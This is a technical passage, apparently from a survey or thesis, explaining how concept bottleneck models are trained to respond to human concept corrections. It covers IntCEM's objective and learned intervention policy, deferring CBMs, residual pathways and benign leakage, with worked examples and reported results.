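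T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to a maximum, which starts at 2 and grows by a factor of 1.005 per training step until it reaches 6. This takes about 220 steps, or about 12 passes through the training data with the batches of 256 photographs used on CUB. Training lasts more than 200 passes. The short early sequences give the model time to learn meaningful concept vectors before much of the training goes toward the policy.

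On CUB, the starting state almost always includes corrections already, although the two label losses are often described as the losses before and after corrections. The probability that the starting mask selects none of the 28 groups is 0.75²⁸, or about 1 in 3,150. The final state has about ten corrected groups on average and practically never all 28. On CelebA, which has six concepts, 18% of sequences start without any correction, and if the policy never repeats itself, about 42% end with every concept at its true value, a state that RandInt rarely reaches.

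*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) restates the IntCEM loss with the model's uncorrected predictions in the first label loss. This matches the original only when the starting probability is zero.

### The objective and its weights

Write ℓ₀ for the label loss at the start of the sequence and ℓ_T for the label loss at its end. The full objective for one photograph is

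L = L_pred + λ_concept · L_concept + λ_roll · L_roll

with

L_pred = (ℓ₀ + γ^T · ℓ_T) / (1 + γ^T).

The prediction loss L_pred is a weighted average of the two label losses. The experimenter sets the factor γ, normally above 1, and raising it to the power T gives the end of a long sequence more weight than the end of a short one.

The concept loss L_concept is the binary cross-entropy of the encoder's own probabilities, averaged over the k concepts. Its weight λ_concept has the same role as λ in joint training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set it to 5 on CUB, 1 on CelebA and 10 on their digit tasks.

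The rollout loss L_roll trains the policy to pick the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the right label. A high weight on this loss, λ_roll, favours quick gains from a few corrections, while a low one suits cases where a person can answer many questions. For each task, the researchers tried values of 5, 1 and 0.1 and kept the model with the largest area under its intervention curve on validation data. The chosen value was 5 for CelebA and 1 for the other tasks. This tuning gave IntCEM a small advantage over the CEMs in the comparison, which had no tuned settings and used RandInt at 0.25 throughout.

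A correction makes the label loss train the vector that matches the concept's true value, as it does under RandInt. This helps most for concepts the encoder gets wrong, but RandInt spreads its corrections over all concepts, including the many the encoder already predicts well. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that choosing the sequence of corrections with a policy puts more of the training on concepts that are hard to predict.

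### How heavy the penalty is

The final state's share of the prediction loss is γ^T / (1 + γ^T). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that γ between 1.1 and 1.5 works well and used 1.1 in their main experiments. The table also includes 0.5 and 2, the lowest and highest values they tested in an ablation. The last column is the average over the six lengths.

| γ | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 6 | Average |
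|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 2% | 12% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 57% | 64% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 77% | 92% | 78% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 98% | 88% |

At the default setting, the heavier penalty is mild. A wrong label counts 1.1 times as much after one correction as before any, and about 1.8 times as much after six. Because the formula divides by 1 + γ^T, the weights before and after the corrections always add up to one, so a longer sequence moves weight from the start to the end without raising the total penalty.

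Such a shift can lead to wrong labels, as in the earlier example of paired errors. Without corrections, f does best by flipping concept 1 whenever concept 2 reads "present", but after a person has corrected concept 1, flipping gives the wrong label. Under RandInt with r = 0.25, f gives the flipped label a probability of 75%.

We can instead train f on IntCEM's prediction loss, with the same starting probability, one added correction and a random choice of concept. Among inputs where concept 2 reads "present", the uncorrected ones have weight 0.5625 · s, where s is the share of the loss on the prediction made before the added correction. Those with concept 1 corrected have weight 0.1875 · s + 0.28125 · (1 − s), because half of the uncorrected cases get that correction in the added step. At γ = 1.1, s is 0.476 and the probability of the flipped label falls to 53%. At γ = 1.5, s is 0.4 and the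 probability falls to 48%. f stops flipping the label at γ = 4/3, where accuracy after a correction of concept 1 jumps from 80% to 100% and accuracy without corrections drops from 100% to 80%.

Most of the change from 75% comes from the added correction itself. With γ = 1, which weights both ends equally, the flipped label would already be down to 55%.

The prediction loss leaves out the label loss at states between the start and end of a sequence. Suppose the label loss is 0.7 at the start of a sequence with T = 2, rises to 0.9 after the first correction and falls to 0.4 after the second. At γ = 1.1 the prediction loss is (0.7 + 1.21 × 0.4) / 2.21, or about 0.54, whatever the middle value is. The rollout loss is computed during the sequence, but it trains the choice of the next concept and does not measure label error.

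Training partly fills this gap, because a state in the middle of one sequence can be the start or end of another. For example, a sequence of length 1 that starts with seven groups corrected trains f on eight, a state that a longer sequence from the same start would skip. Still, the objective doesn't compare the loss before a correction with the loss just after it, so a model can score well even if some single corrections make its answers worse. A person who stops after one question gets the model's answer at one of these intermediate states. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore measures the loss at every intermediate state along 512 random orders of correction, as well as at the end.

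### Results with random corrections

The 2023 experiments cover five tasks: CUB with 112 concepts, CUB with 22 concepts, CelebA, MNIST-Add, and an incomplete version of MNIST-Add. In MNIST-Add, the input is 12 images of handwritten single digits, and the label indicates whether their sum is at least 30, half of the largest possible sum. The concepts are the digits' values, encoded as 72 yes-or-no entries in 12 groups. The incomplete version withholds four of these groups.

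Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave IntCEM and CEM the same encoder and label predictor and trained each model from five random initialisations. At test time a program corrected groups of concepts in random order, so IntCEM could not benefit from choosing more useful concepts to correct. The table gives the mean result for IntCEM, then for CEM. Results are label accuracy in per cent, except on the digit tasks, where they are AUC.

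| Task | 25% of groups corrected | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 88.5 / 84.1 | 96.1 / 89.7 | 99.0 / 94.0 | 99.9 / 96.8 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 78.3 / 77.8 | 85.9 / 82.3 | 91.7 / 86.9 | 96.5 / 91.5 |
| CelebA | 42.3 / 33.3 | 52.0 / 38.8 | 57.0 / 41.6 | 70.0 / 48.1 |
| MNIST-Add | 93.8 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 93.4 | 97.5 / 95.0 | 99.5 / 96.7 |
| MNIST-Add, incomplete | 90.9 / 88.2 | 92.1 / 89.1 | 93.5 / 90.4 | 95.0 / 91.5 |

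IntCEM comes out ahead of CEM on every task, but the lead doesn't always come from corrections. On the digit tasks it was already about 2 and 3 points ahead before any corrections, and full correction added less than a point to either lead. On CUB with 112 concepts, it started a point behind. Once 14 of the 28 concept groups were corrected, it was 6.5 points ahead and nearly as accurate as a CEM with all 28 corrected. On the 22-concept version, the difference after a quarter of the corrections was within the variation between training runs, and IntCEM moved ahead later.

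IntCEM's lead grows most on CelebA, from 7 points without corrections to almost 22 with all six concepts corrected. The six concepts alone leave four classes possible, and the ordinary CBMs, which had no other information once all six were corrected, ended between 29% and 31%. IntCEM's 70% must therefore be due in large part to the information its vectors hold about the face beyond the six concepts.

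IntCEM leaks, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the leakage helps it. The vector that a correction puts in place can carry leaked information, so the loss after a sequence of corrections rewards the model for putting useful information there. The researchers measured leakage by how much each concept's representation reveals about the other concepts. On CelebA, IntCEM's leakage score was 50.9% and CEM's was 40.6%. IntCEM also leaked more on three of the other four tasks, all except the 22-concept version of CUB. These are correlations, and the researchers call the study preliminary. Nobody has yet reported training an IntCEM with less leakage to see how much of the CelebA gain would remain.

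Models have less to gain from leakage on CUB because its concept set is complete. With every concept corrected, the best ordinary CBM reached 99.0%, higher than the CEM and less than a point below IntCEM. IntCEM's advantage on CUB comes when only some of the concepts are corrected. With half the groups corrected, no ordinary CBM got above 92.3%.

These 2023 results come from two real image collections and one artificial task, with a program supplying correct values. They are measured in accuracy or AUC, not label loss, so they can't show whether the predicted probabilities got better or worse. Later audits qualify them. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, for example, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained IntCEM and a matched CEM on fixed CUB image features and found that IntCEM had a higher label loss when only some of a bird's concepts had been corrected.

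The sequences also make training slower. On CUB, one pass through the data took 65 seconds for IntCEM and 41 for CEM. IntCEM needed 224 passes on average and CEM 174, though both numbers varied a good deal between runs. In total, IntCEM took about four hours to train and CEM about two. The researchers warn that these timings depend heavily on hardware and implementation.

### Which settings matter

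Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the main settings one at a time, on CUB only. They used IntCEM's own policy to choose which concepts to correct in IntCEM, but used CooP, the best of the existing rules for choosing concepts, for the comparison CEM. The curves therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of how concepts were chosen.

Varying γ from 0.5 to 2 had little effect, even though it raised the final state's average share of the prediction loss from 12% to 88%. A higher γ gave slightly lower accuracy without corrections and slightly higher accuracy after a few of them, as intended. At γ = 0.5, the loss penalises errors *less* after more corrections, the opposite of what the argument against RandInt supports, but the model still responds well to corrections. So the heavier penalty is probably not the main reason for the gain on CUB.

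The starting mask may explain why γ matters so little. With about seven groups corrected at the start and ten at the end, both label losses train f on mixtures of true and predicted values, and a linear f that handles one mixture will tend to handle the other. On CUB the choice of corrections doesn't seem to account for the gain either, since an IntCEM trained on random sequences did almost as well there under random corrections (on CelebA it did far worse). IntCEM differs from RandInt in other ways that might explain the gain. It computes the label loss on two corrected states per photograph, it trains on more corrections, and its starting mask covers whole groups, as the test does. No published ablation separates these differences, so it is unclear which matters most. Training a CEM with RandInt on whole groups, with two draws per photograph, would be an informative comparison and take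 little compute.

The settings for the sequences had a more visible effect. With a maximum length of 1 or a starting probability of 0.75, accuracy rose more slowly as corrections were made. The researchers attribute this to sequences that are too short to prepare the model for long chains of corrections. With a high starting probability, the starting mask also probably includes the most informative concepts already, so those added later make less difference. At every setting, IntCEM overtook the CEM by about 12 corrected groups. The researchers recommend a maximum length between 5 and 10 and a starting probability of at most 0.5.

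Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the loss weights λ_roll and λ_concept from 0 to 10. IntCEM overtook the CEM within five corrections at every value, even when either weight was zero. Its accuracy before any corrections fell most when λ_concept was small or λ_roll was large. The researchers advise focusing tuning on λ_concept, which any jointly trained CBM needs anyway.

### The same loss in other models

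The objective doesn't require two vectors per concept, so the researchers also added L_pred and L_roll to jointly trained ordinary CBMs and tested them on the 22-concept version of CUB. When f received logits, the new loss raised the CBM's accuracy after many corrections. With few corrections, accuracy varied widely between runs and stayed well below IntCEM's. When f received probabilities, the new loss didn't improve accuracy at any number of corrections and sometimes reduced it.

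They give two reasons. An ordinary CBM represents each concept with only one number, which hurts performance when the concept set is incomplete. It also loses the gradient from the label loss at every corrected concept, as under RandInt, whereas a CEM still has a vector there to train.

Long sequences make this worse. With seven groups, a starting probability of 0.25 and lengths up to 6, about 29% of sequences end with every group corrected if the policy never repeats a group. In an ordinary CBM, the label loss at the end of such a sequence trains f but not the encoder. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that a higher penalty after corrections is not enough to make a model competitive both with and without corrections. The only test used an incomplete concept set, where ordinary CBMs are weakest, so the loss might do better with all 112 concepts.

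Singhi and colleagues extended IntCEM in another way, by adding a small network that runs after each correction. As in the PSCBM, correcting one concept also revises related ones, but here the added network makes the revisions, and it doesn't change the values a person has supplied. The network can be trained afterwards on a frozen model, or together with an IntCEM, whose training already includes the necessary sequences of corrections.

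In the joint version, f receives the revised concepts at the end of the sequence, and the concept loss becomes

½ · [ L_concept + (CE(κ₀, c) + γ^T · CE(κ_T, c)) / (1 + γ^T) ]

where κ₀ and κ_T are the revised concept values at the start and the end. The heavier penalty thus applies to wrong concepts as well as wrong labels. The authors report that a standard CBM on CUB needs about 13 corrections per image to go from 68% to 90% accuracy. Across the CBMs, CEMs and IntCEMs they tested, revising the other concepts reduced the number of corrections needed to reach a given target, in some cases by more than 70%.

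## Learning which concept to ask about during training

The number of corrections a photograph needs also depends on which concepts a person corrects first. IntCEM makes that choice with its intervention policy, the small network that extends each training sequence. After training, the same network selects which concepts to ask a person about.

### What the policy receives and returns

The policy ψ takes as input the current list of concept vectors and the mask of concepts corrected so far, which on CUB contain 1,792 and 112 numbers respectively. In the list, each corrected concept already has the vector for its true value. The mask, which the label predictor f never receives, lets the policy distinguish a confirmed concept from a confident prediction.

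The policy outputs a probability for each possible next correction. When concepts form mutually exclusive groups, it outputs one probability per group, which makes 28 for CUB. The policy network has four hidden layers of 128, 128, 64 and 64 units and adds only about 1% to the number of weights in the model. During training, the program draws the next correction at random from these probabilities. When the model is in use, the program picks the most probable concept that the person has not yet supplied.

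### Imitating an oracle

The policy learns by imitating an oracle called Skyline. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) introduced Skyline as a standard for judging rules that choose which concept to ask about. Skyline needs the true label and the true concept values. The training data contain both, but they are unknown for a new photograph, so Skyline can't be used there.

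Write P(y | μ) for the probability that f gives the true label y when the mask is μ. At each step, Skyline tries every possible next correction and picks

i* = the concept i for which P(y | μ with i added) is highest.

On CUB this requires up to 28 runs of f per step, which takes little compute because f is a single linear layer and the encoder does not have to run again. Because Skyline does not check whether the encoder had the concept wrong, it can pick a concept that the encoder already put at 0.8 if moving it to 1 helps the label prediction most.

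The rollout loss penalises the policy for giving Skyline's choice a low probability. For a sequence of T corrections it is

L_roll = −(1/T) · [ln ψ(i*₁) + … + ln ψ(i*_T)]

where ψ(i*ₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to Skyline's choice at step t. The policy's own draws decide which corrections the sequence contains, and Skyline only supplies the target at each step. The policy therefore gets practice in the states that its own choices lead to, including those that follow a poor choice. It can't match Skyline perfectly, because two photographs that look the same to the policy may have different labels and call for different corrections.

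### How the label loss reaches the policy

Skyline accounts for only the next correction. The label loss at the end of a sequence reflects all the corrections together, so training on it could lead the policy to choose concepts whose benefit comes later. But the gradient can't pass through the random draw that picks each concept, because a tiny change in the policy's probabilities usually leaves the drawn concept unchanged and occasionally switches it to another.

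Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which works as follows.

1. For each concept i, the program draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise hᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).
2. It adds hᵢ to ln ψᵢ and selects the concept with the highest sum. This selects each concept with exactly the probability that the policy gave it.
3. It also puts the sums through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares s₁ to sₖ that add up to 1 and change smoothly with the policy's output.
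4. The mask receives the hard choice, a 1 for the selected concept and 0 for the rest. When the gradient flows back, the program treats the choice as if it had been the smooth shares.

The last step is an approximation, since the gradient belongs to a calculation that the model did not actually perform.

The label loss must also have a slope with respect to the mask, and it does. In a concept embedding model, the mask entry μᵢ changes the mixing weight, which changes the mixture that f receives. If G is again the gradient of the label loss with respect to that mixture, the chain rule gives the slope

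(cᵢ − pᵢ) · G · (vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻).

The first factor is the encoder's error on the concept. The rest measures how strongly the label loss changes with that concept. The label loss therefore trains the policy to favour concepts that the encoder gets wrong and that matter for the label.

### One step with three concepts

The numbers in this example are invented. A photograph shows a raven, and f gives "raven" a probability of 0.40. Nobody has corrected anything yet, and the sequence has length 1. All three concepts are present in the bird.

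| Concept | Encoder's probability | "Raven" after correcting it | Policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large size | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Black beak | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Wedge-shaped tail | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Skyline picks size, because correcting it raises the probability of "raven" to 0.70. The policy assigned size a probability of only 0.30, so the rollout loss is −ln 0.30, about 1.20. The gradient of this loss with respect to the policy's raw scores is −0.70 for size, +0.10 for beak and +0.60 for tail. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the score for size goes up and the other two go down.

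The program now randomly draws a concept to correct. Suppose the random numbers are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which give noise of 0.09, 0.37 and 0.67. Adding these to the logarithms of the policy's probabilities gives −1.12 for size, −1.94 for beak and 0.16 for tail. The tail has the highest sum, so the program corrects it, although Skyline would have chosen the size. The label loss falls from −ln 0.40 = 0.92 to −ln 0.55 = 0.60.

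The softmax turns the three sums into shares of 0.20, 0.09 and 0.71. Suppose the slopes of the final label loss with respect to the mask entries are −0.70 for size, −0.02 for beak and −0.30 for tail. Their average, weighted by the shares, is −0.36. The gradient for each raw score is the concept's share times the difference between its slope and this average, or about −0.07 for size, +0.03 for beak and +0.04 for tail (before the weight that the loss puts on the final state). So the label loss also shifts the policy from tail to size, though much more weakly than the rollout loss does here.

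### The rules used for comparison

The random rule picks uniformly at random from the concepts that the person has not yet corrected. The uncertainty rule picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Chauhan and colleagues proposed CooP (Cooperative Prediction), which picks the concept with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of the concept's uncertainty and the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted label, minus the cost of asking.

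In the raven example, the uncertainty rule would ask about the tail, at 0.50, rather than the size, which the encoder gets badly wrong but with some confidence. CooP's second term does not always help with this, because Chauhan and colleagues average the label's probability over the concept's possible values before comparing it with the present probability. If one answer would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and an equally likely one would lower it to 0.1, the expected change is zero, even though either answer would make the label much more certain. In their test on CUB, each term alone beat the best fixed order of questions, and the two together beat either one.

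### What learning the policy adds

On trained IntCEMs, the corrections chosen by the learned policy raised accuracy at least as much as CooP's. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then ran two ablations to test whether training the policy together with the rest of the model matters.

In the first, they trained an IntCEM, froze it, and then fitted a separate policy to imitate Skyline. This separate policy did worse than the one learned jointly. However, the joint policy had advantages besides the timing of its training. The separate policy learned from 5,000 examples of Skyline's choices, repeated 100 times. On CUB, the joint policy learned from a new Skyline choice at every step of every sequence, or more than three million choices at the reported settings. The separate policy also had a different network, was trained on random masks instead of states produced by its own choices, and had no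 label loss to learn from. Fitting it to a few million examples would show how much of the gap is due to joint learning itself.

The second ablation replaced the policy's choices during training with random ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that this significantly reduced accuracy after corrections, and conclude that learning the policy is part of why IntCEM responds well even to random corrections. When the corrections made after training were also random, accuracy fell by a large amount on CelebA but only a small amount on CUB.

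A model trained on random sequences has no policy and therefore no rollout loss, so the ablation changes two things at once. The rollout loss can affect more than the policy, because the policy takes the concept vectors as input and the gradient can continue into the encoder that produces them. Results without any corrections suggest that this happens. On CelebA, raising the weight λ_roll from 0.1 to 5 raised label accuracy from 30.7% to 38.1% and also raised concept accuracy. The choice of question can't explain these gains, because no concepts had been corrected. On CUB, the same change lowered label accuracy from 77.8% to 76.2%. Part of the drop in accuracy on CelebA in the second ablation therefore probably comes from the missing rollout loss rather than the random order. Training an IntCEM on random sequences while keeping the rollout loss would separate the two effects.

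The opposite case, with λ_roll at zero, exists only for CUB. The policy then learns only from the label loss, yet IntCEM still overtook the CEM, as described earlier. This could be because the label loss alone trains a good policy, or because the rest of the model responds so well to corrections that the policy hardly matters.

### Beating another model's oracle

In their 2023 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues claim that an IntCEM with many random corrections is more accurate than a CEM whose corrections Skyline has chosen. They describe this as exceeding the best performance that a CEM can theoretically reach.

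The result is less surprising than it sounds. Skyline chooses corrections for one particular model, using that model's f and concept vectors. It can change the order in which the CEM receives true values, but not what the CEM does with them. Once every concept is corrected, the order no longer matters, and at that point IntCEM was ahead of the CEM on both CUB and CelebA. The curve of an IntCEM with random corrections must therefore end above the CEM's Skyline curve, and the claim for "many" corrections largely reflects this difference at the end of the curves. IntCEM with its best rule also passes the CEM's Skyline after very few corrections, which is more informative because the choice of concepts still matters at that stage.

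Skyline isn't a strict upper limit, even for its own model. Suppose the right label's probability starts at 0.40, and correcting concept A alone moves it to 0.35, B alone to 0.30 and C alone to 0.45. Correcting A and B together raises it to 0.90, while correcting C with either of them gives at most 0.50. Skyline corrects C first because that helps most immediately, so it reaches only 0.50 after two corrections. Chauhan and colleagues call Skyline an approximate ceiling because it doesn't search every order, which would be infeasible (28 groups can be ordered in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways). They also saw accuracy fall after some of Skyline's corrections, which they attributed to its one-step search and to concepts that were rare in the training data. Skyline has to correct something at every step, so when every remaining correction does harm, it chooses the least harmful.

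### What the policy costs

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that IntCEM's fast policy can make up for its longer training, which takes about two extra hours on CUB. The learned policy is faster than CooP because it runs once before each question, while CooP has to run f for every candidate concept.

They describe the policy as up to about twice as fast as CooP, but in their timings it is at most 1.7 times as fast. On CUB, the learned policy took 2.90 on average and CooP took 4.77. On CelebA, with six concepts, CooP was slightly faster, at 0.73 against 0.76. The column headings give the unit as milliseconds, but the caption gives it as microseconds. Picking a concept at random took 2.91 on CUB, so almost all of the learned policy's time seems to go into work that any rule for choosing a concept needs.

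If the unit is milliseconds, the policy saves about 1.9 milliseconds per question on CUB. It would take about four million questions to make up for the two extra hours of training, or about two and a half million if CooP also needs the 45 minutes that tuning its weights could take. A person needs seconds to answer each question, so the policy's speed matters much less than how well it chooses. Speed would matter more with thousands of concepts, because CooP takes longer as the number of concepts grows.

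### Learning when to hand a concept to a person who may be wrong

IntCEM's policy ranks the possible questions but never rules out a question as not worth asking. It is trained only with true concept values, so its training doesn't account for people answering incorrectly. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) does account for human error. Its method builds on learning to defer, in which a model passes a case to a human when the human is more likely to be right.

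A deferring CBM (DCBM) gives each predictor one extra output, which means "ask the person". The predictor for a yes-or-no concept can then output "present", "absent" or "ask". The label predictor has the same option, so on CUB it chooses among 200 species and "ask". When a predictor outputs "ask", the model uses the person's answer instead, even if that answer is wrong.

Let d, between 0 and 1, be the cost of asking (the paper writes it as λ). For each concept and for the label, the ideal loss is

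- 0 if the model answers and is right, and 1 if it answers and is wrong;
- d if it asks and the person is right, and d + 1 if it asks and the person is wrong.

Asking is worthwhile when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's chance of error plus d, the penalty for asking. If the model is 70% sure of a concept, a person who is right 95% of the time is worth asking when d is below 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A person who is right 60% of the time is not worth asking even if d is 0.

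This loss moves in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Pugnana and colleagues replace it with a smooth one. For one concept or label with true value k and a person's answer h, it is

Ψ(k) + (1 − d) · [h = k] · Ψ(ask) + d · [h ≠ k] · Σⱼ Ψ(j)

where Ψ(j) is, in the simplest version, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to output j. A square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the real answers, leaving out "ask". The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards asking on training examples where the person was right, and does so less when asking is expensive. The third pushes probability away from "ask" where the person was wrong.

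The smooth loss leads to the same decisions as the ideal one. Suppose that for a certain kind of photograph the person is right with probability a, and the most likely answer is right with probability b. Averaged over such photographs, that answer gets a total weight of b + d(1 − a) in the loss, and "ask" gets (1 − d)a. The model's best probabilities are proportional to these weights, so "ask" gets the highest probability exactly when a is greater than b + d, which is equivalent to the rule from the previous paragraphs.

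Pugnana and colleagues prove this agreement for the whole model, provided the predictors share no trainable weights and the label loss does not affect the concepts. They meet these conditions by training an image encoder first, freezing it, and fitting each concept predictor separately. The label predictor f learns from true concept values, as in an independent CBM, so the person's answers train the model when to ask but don't train f to use them.

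### How the simulated people err

The experiments use three datasets, and a program supplies most of the person's answers. (The figures here come from the preprint of March 2025; Pugnana and colleagues later presented the work at NeurIPS 2025.)

The first dataset is synthetic, with 1,000 examples. The simulated person gives the right answer with a fixed probability of 100%, 80% or 60%, so the errors don't depend on how hard a case is. The second, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs, and the simulated person labels them with answers that real people gave, including their mistakes. The dataset has no human answers for the 16 concepts, so the simulated person always answers those correctly. On CUB, the simulated person always knows the species, but its concept answers are drawn at random according to how unsure the original crowdworkers were, so errors cluster on attributes that are hard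 to see.

With a person who is always right, the synthetic data show what the cost d does.

| Cost of asking | Label accuracy | Labels the model gives itself | Concepts the model gives itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 98.0% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 95.0% | 83% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 95% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |

The top row's result is unimpressive because the person does nearly all the work. At a cost of 0.15, accuracy is 12 points higher than for a model that never asks, but the person still supplies almost two thirds of the concepts and a sixth of the labels. At the same cost, a version that could ask only about concepts reached 90.7%, and one that could ask only for the label reached 88.4%. The preprint's abstract describes high performance "at the cost of deferring more to humans". The NeurIPS abstract changes this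 to "by deferring only when needed", but the table fits the preprint's wording better.

The CIFAR-10H concept set is incomplete. It cannot separate a deer from a cat, for example, so asking a human for the label can help when correcting concepts cannot. With no penalty for asking, the full DCBM reached 98.4% accuracy and still labelled 82% of the images itself. The version that asked only about concepts reached 90.7%, and an ordinary network that could ask for the label reached 94.7%. With a penalty of 0.5, the DCBM fell to 82.9%, below the ordinary network's 87.8%.

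Asking about concepts brought no benefit on CUB, the dataset used to test a person who gets concepts wrong. The full DCBM was about as accurate as a version that could ask only for the species. When the cost of asking was 0.05 or less, both were nearly perfect, but only because they handed almost every bird to a person who always knew the species. Pugnana and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the person's errors on the concepts. Asking about concepts can still help with individual photographs. For one picture of a sparrow, the model asked about five of the 112 concepts, including some about parts of the bird hidden by grass or the camera angle. Some of the answers were wrong, but together they changed the model's prediction from a wrong species to the right one.

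### Two different pictures of the person

IntCEM assumes that the person is always right and will answer one question after another, and each answer can change the next question. DCBM training allows for the person's mistakes and adds a penalty for asking. To learn where the person errs, a DCBM needs that person's answers on the training photographs as well as the true values, and few concept datasets include such answers. It also assumes that the people who use the model make the same kinds of mistakes as those who supplied the answers. Pugnana and colleagues assume a single person and set the same penalty for asking about concepts and labels, though they expect concepts to be easier to supply.

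DCBMs and IntCEM also use different criteria for choosing questions. A DCBM asks about any concept that the person is sufficiently more likely than the model to get right, even if the answer could not change the predicted species. Each concept has its own loss and the predictors work independently, so the model decides on all its concept questions at once, and an answer about the wings cannot make a question about the beak unnecessary. IntCEM's policy is designed to choose the correction that most helps the label prediction, but it cannot account for a person being good at colours and poor at beak shapes.

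Pugnana and colleagues also tried a joint version, closer to IntCEM, in which the label predictor trains on a mixture of the model's estimate and the person's answer, with the answer weighted by the probability of asking. On the synthetic data, with a person who was always right, its label accuracy stayed within about two points of the separately trained version's for every penalty for asking up to 0.30. If the person's answers contain errors, this version trains the label predictor on wrong corrections, which IntCEM never does.

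## Training on the fully corrected state when the model has a residual pathway

A deferring CBM can make up for missing concepts by asking a person for the label. A residual pathway instead gives f extra values from the photograph, but f may then predict the label from those values alone, in which case correcting a concept has no effect.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a single residual unit carries the label and f uses only that unit. The ordinary label loss does not penalise this. The predicted concepts p and the residual values z come from the same photograph, so z can carry anything that p reveals about the species.

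Once f predicts well from z, its concept weights also nearly stop growing. If f is linear and gives the right species a probability P, the gradient for the weight between concept i and that species is −(1 − P) · pᵢ. When z alone brings P to 0.99, that gradient is only −0.01 · pᵢ.

Suppose that on a new photograph of a raven, z wrongly adds 3 more points to "crow" than to "raven", and large size adds only 0.5 points to "raven". Correcting the size from 0.2 to 1 then adds 0.4 points to "raven", so the model still answers "crow".

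### A label loss with every concept corrected

To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss, which scores f when every labelled concept has its true value. For a hybrid CBM, whose bottleneck holds the concept values and a block of free units, it is

L_int = E[ ℓ(y, f(c, z)) ]

where z still comes from the photograph. In a CEM, f instead receives the "present" or "absent" vector that matches each true value. The full training loss is

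L = E[ ℓ(y, f(p, z)) ] + λ_concept · L_concept + λ_int · L_int

Computing the extra term takes one more run of f per photograph but no second run of the encoder. In a CEM, it increased training time by about 10%.

In a CBM without a residual pathway, L_int is the label loss used in independent training, and it trains only f. With a residual pathway, the gradient of L_int also reaches z, so z learns to carry label information that the true concepts lack.

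L_int also encourages f to use the concepts, because the true values can contain information that the encoder did not extract from the photograph. As long as z predicts the species imperfectly, giving weight to c can lower L_int.

That incentive disappears if the network memorises its training photographs. f can then get every training label right from the residual values, so both label losses can approach zero while f ignores the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga took precautions against memorisation on SUN Attributes, which has 717 classes of scene photographs and only about 20 examples of each. For some models, he randomly switched off 75% of the residual units during training to make f rely more on the concepts.

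### When leakage is benign

Many researchers would rather remove the extra information. Parisini, Chakraborti, Harbron and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores for measuring leakage and guidelines for reducing it. The minimal CBM from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* is trained with a penalty on anything in a concept's representation that the concept's true value cannot predict. If the penalty works perfectly, correcting a concept changes only that concept.

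Espinosa Zarlenga objects that this also discards information needed to predict the label when the concept set is incomplete. He calls leakage benign when it satisfies sufficiency and localisation. His general definition divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes and a residual part. In a hybrid CBM, the first part is the predicted concept values Ĉ, and the residual is the free units Z, which all the concepts share.

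*Sufficiency* means that the residual holds everything the photograph reveals about the label beyond the true concepts:

I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

*Localisation* means that each concept's information about the label sits in the value that a correction changes:

I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here C₋ᵢ stands for all the true concepts except concept i, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the corresponding predictions. The right side is what the true value of concept i adds to the other true concepts. The left side is what its predicted value adds to the residual and the other predictions. If the residual already contains the concept's information, the left side is too small.

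As an example, suppose that four equally common species each have a different combination of two beak shapes and two leg colours. Beak shape is the only labelled concept, the encoder always predicts it correctly, and the photograph shows both features. The concept then supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species. The table compares three possible residuals. Both conditions require a value of 1 bit, and the last column gives the lowest L_int that any f can reach.

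| What the residual holds | Sufficiency | Localisation | Lowest L_int |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Leg colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The species itself | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Leakage is harmless only when the residual holds leg colour. But L_int can also reach zero when the residual holds the species, and f can then make its prediction without using the beak.

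### From a low L_int to a model that uses its concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int gives sufficiency, under some assumptions. For a given encoder, the best f assigns each species its true probability given C and Z. Its average loss is then the entropy H(Y | C, Z), which is the uncertainty about the species that remains once C and Z are known. This can be written as

H(Y | C, Z) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; Z | C)

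The first term on the right depends only on the data, so lowering L_int means raising I(Y; Z | C). Because the model computes Z from the photograph, I(Y; Z | C) can't exceed I(Y; X | C), and Z is sufficient when the two are equal.

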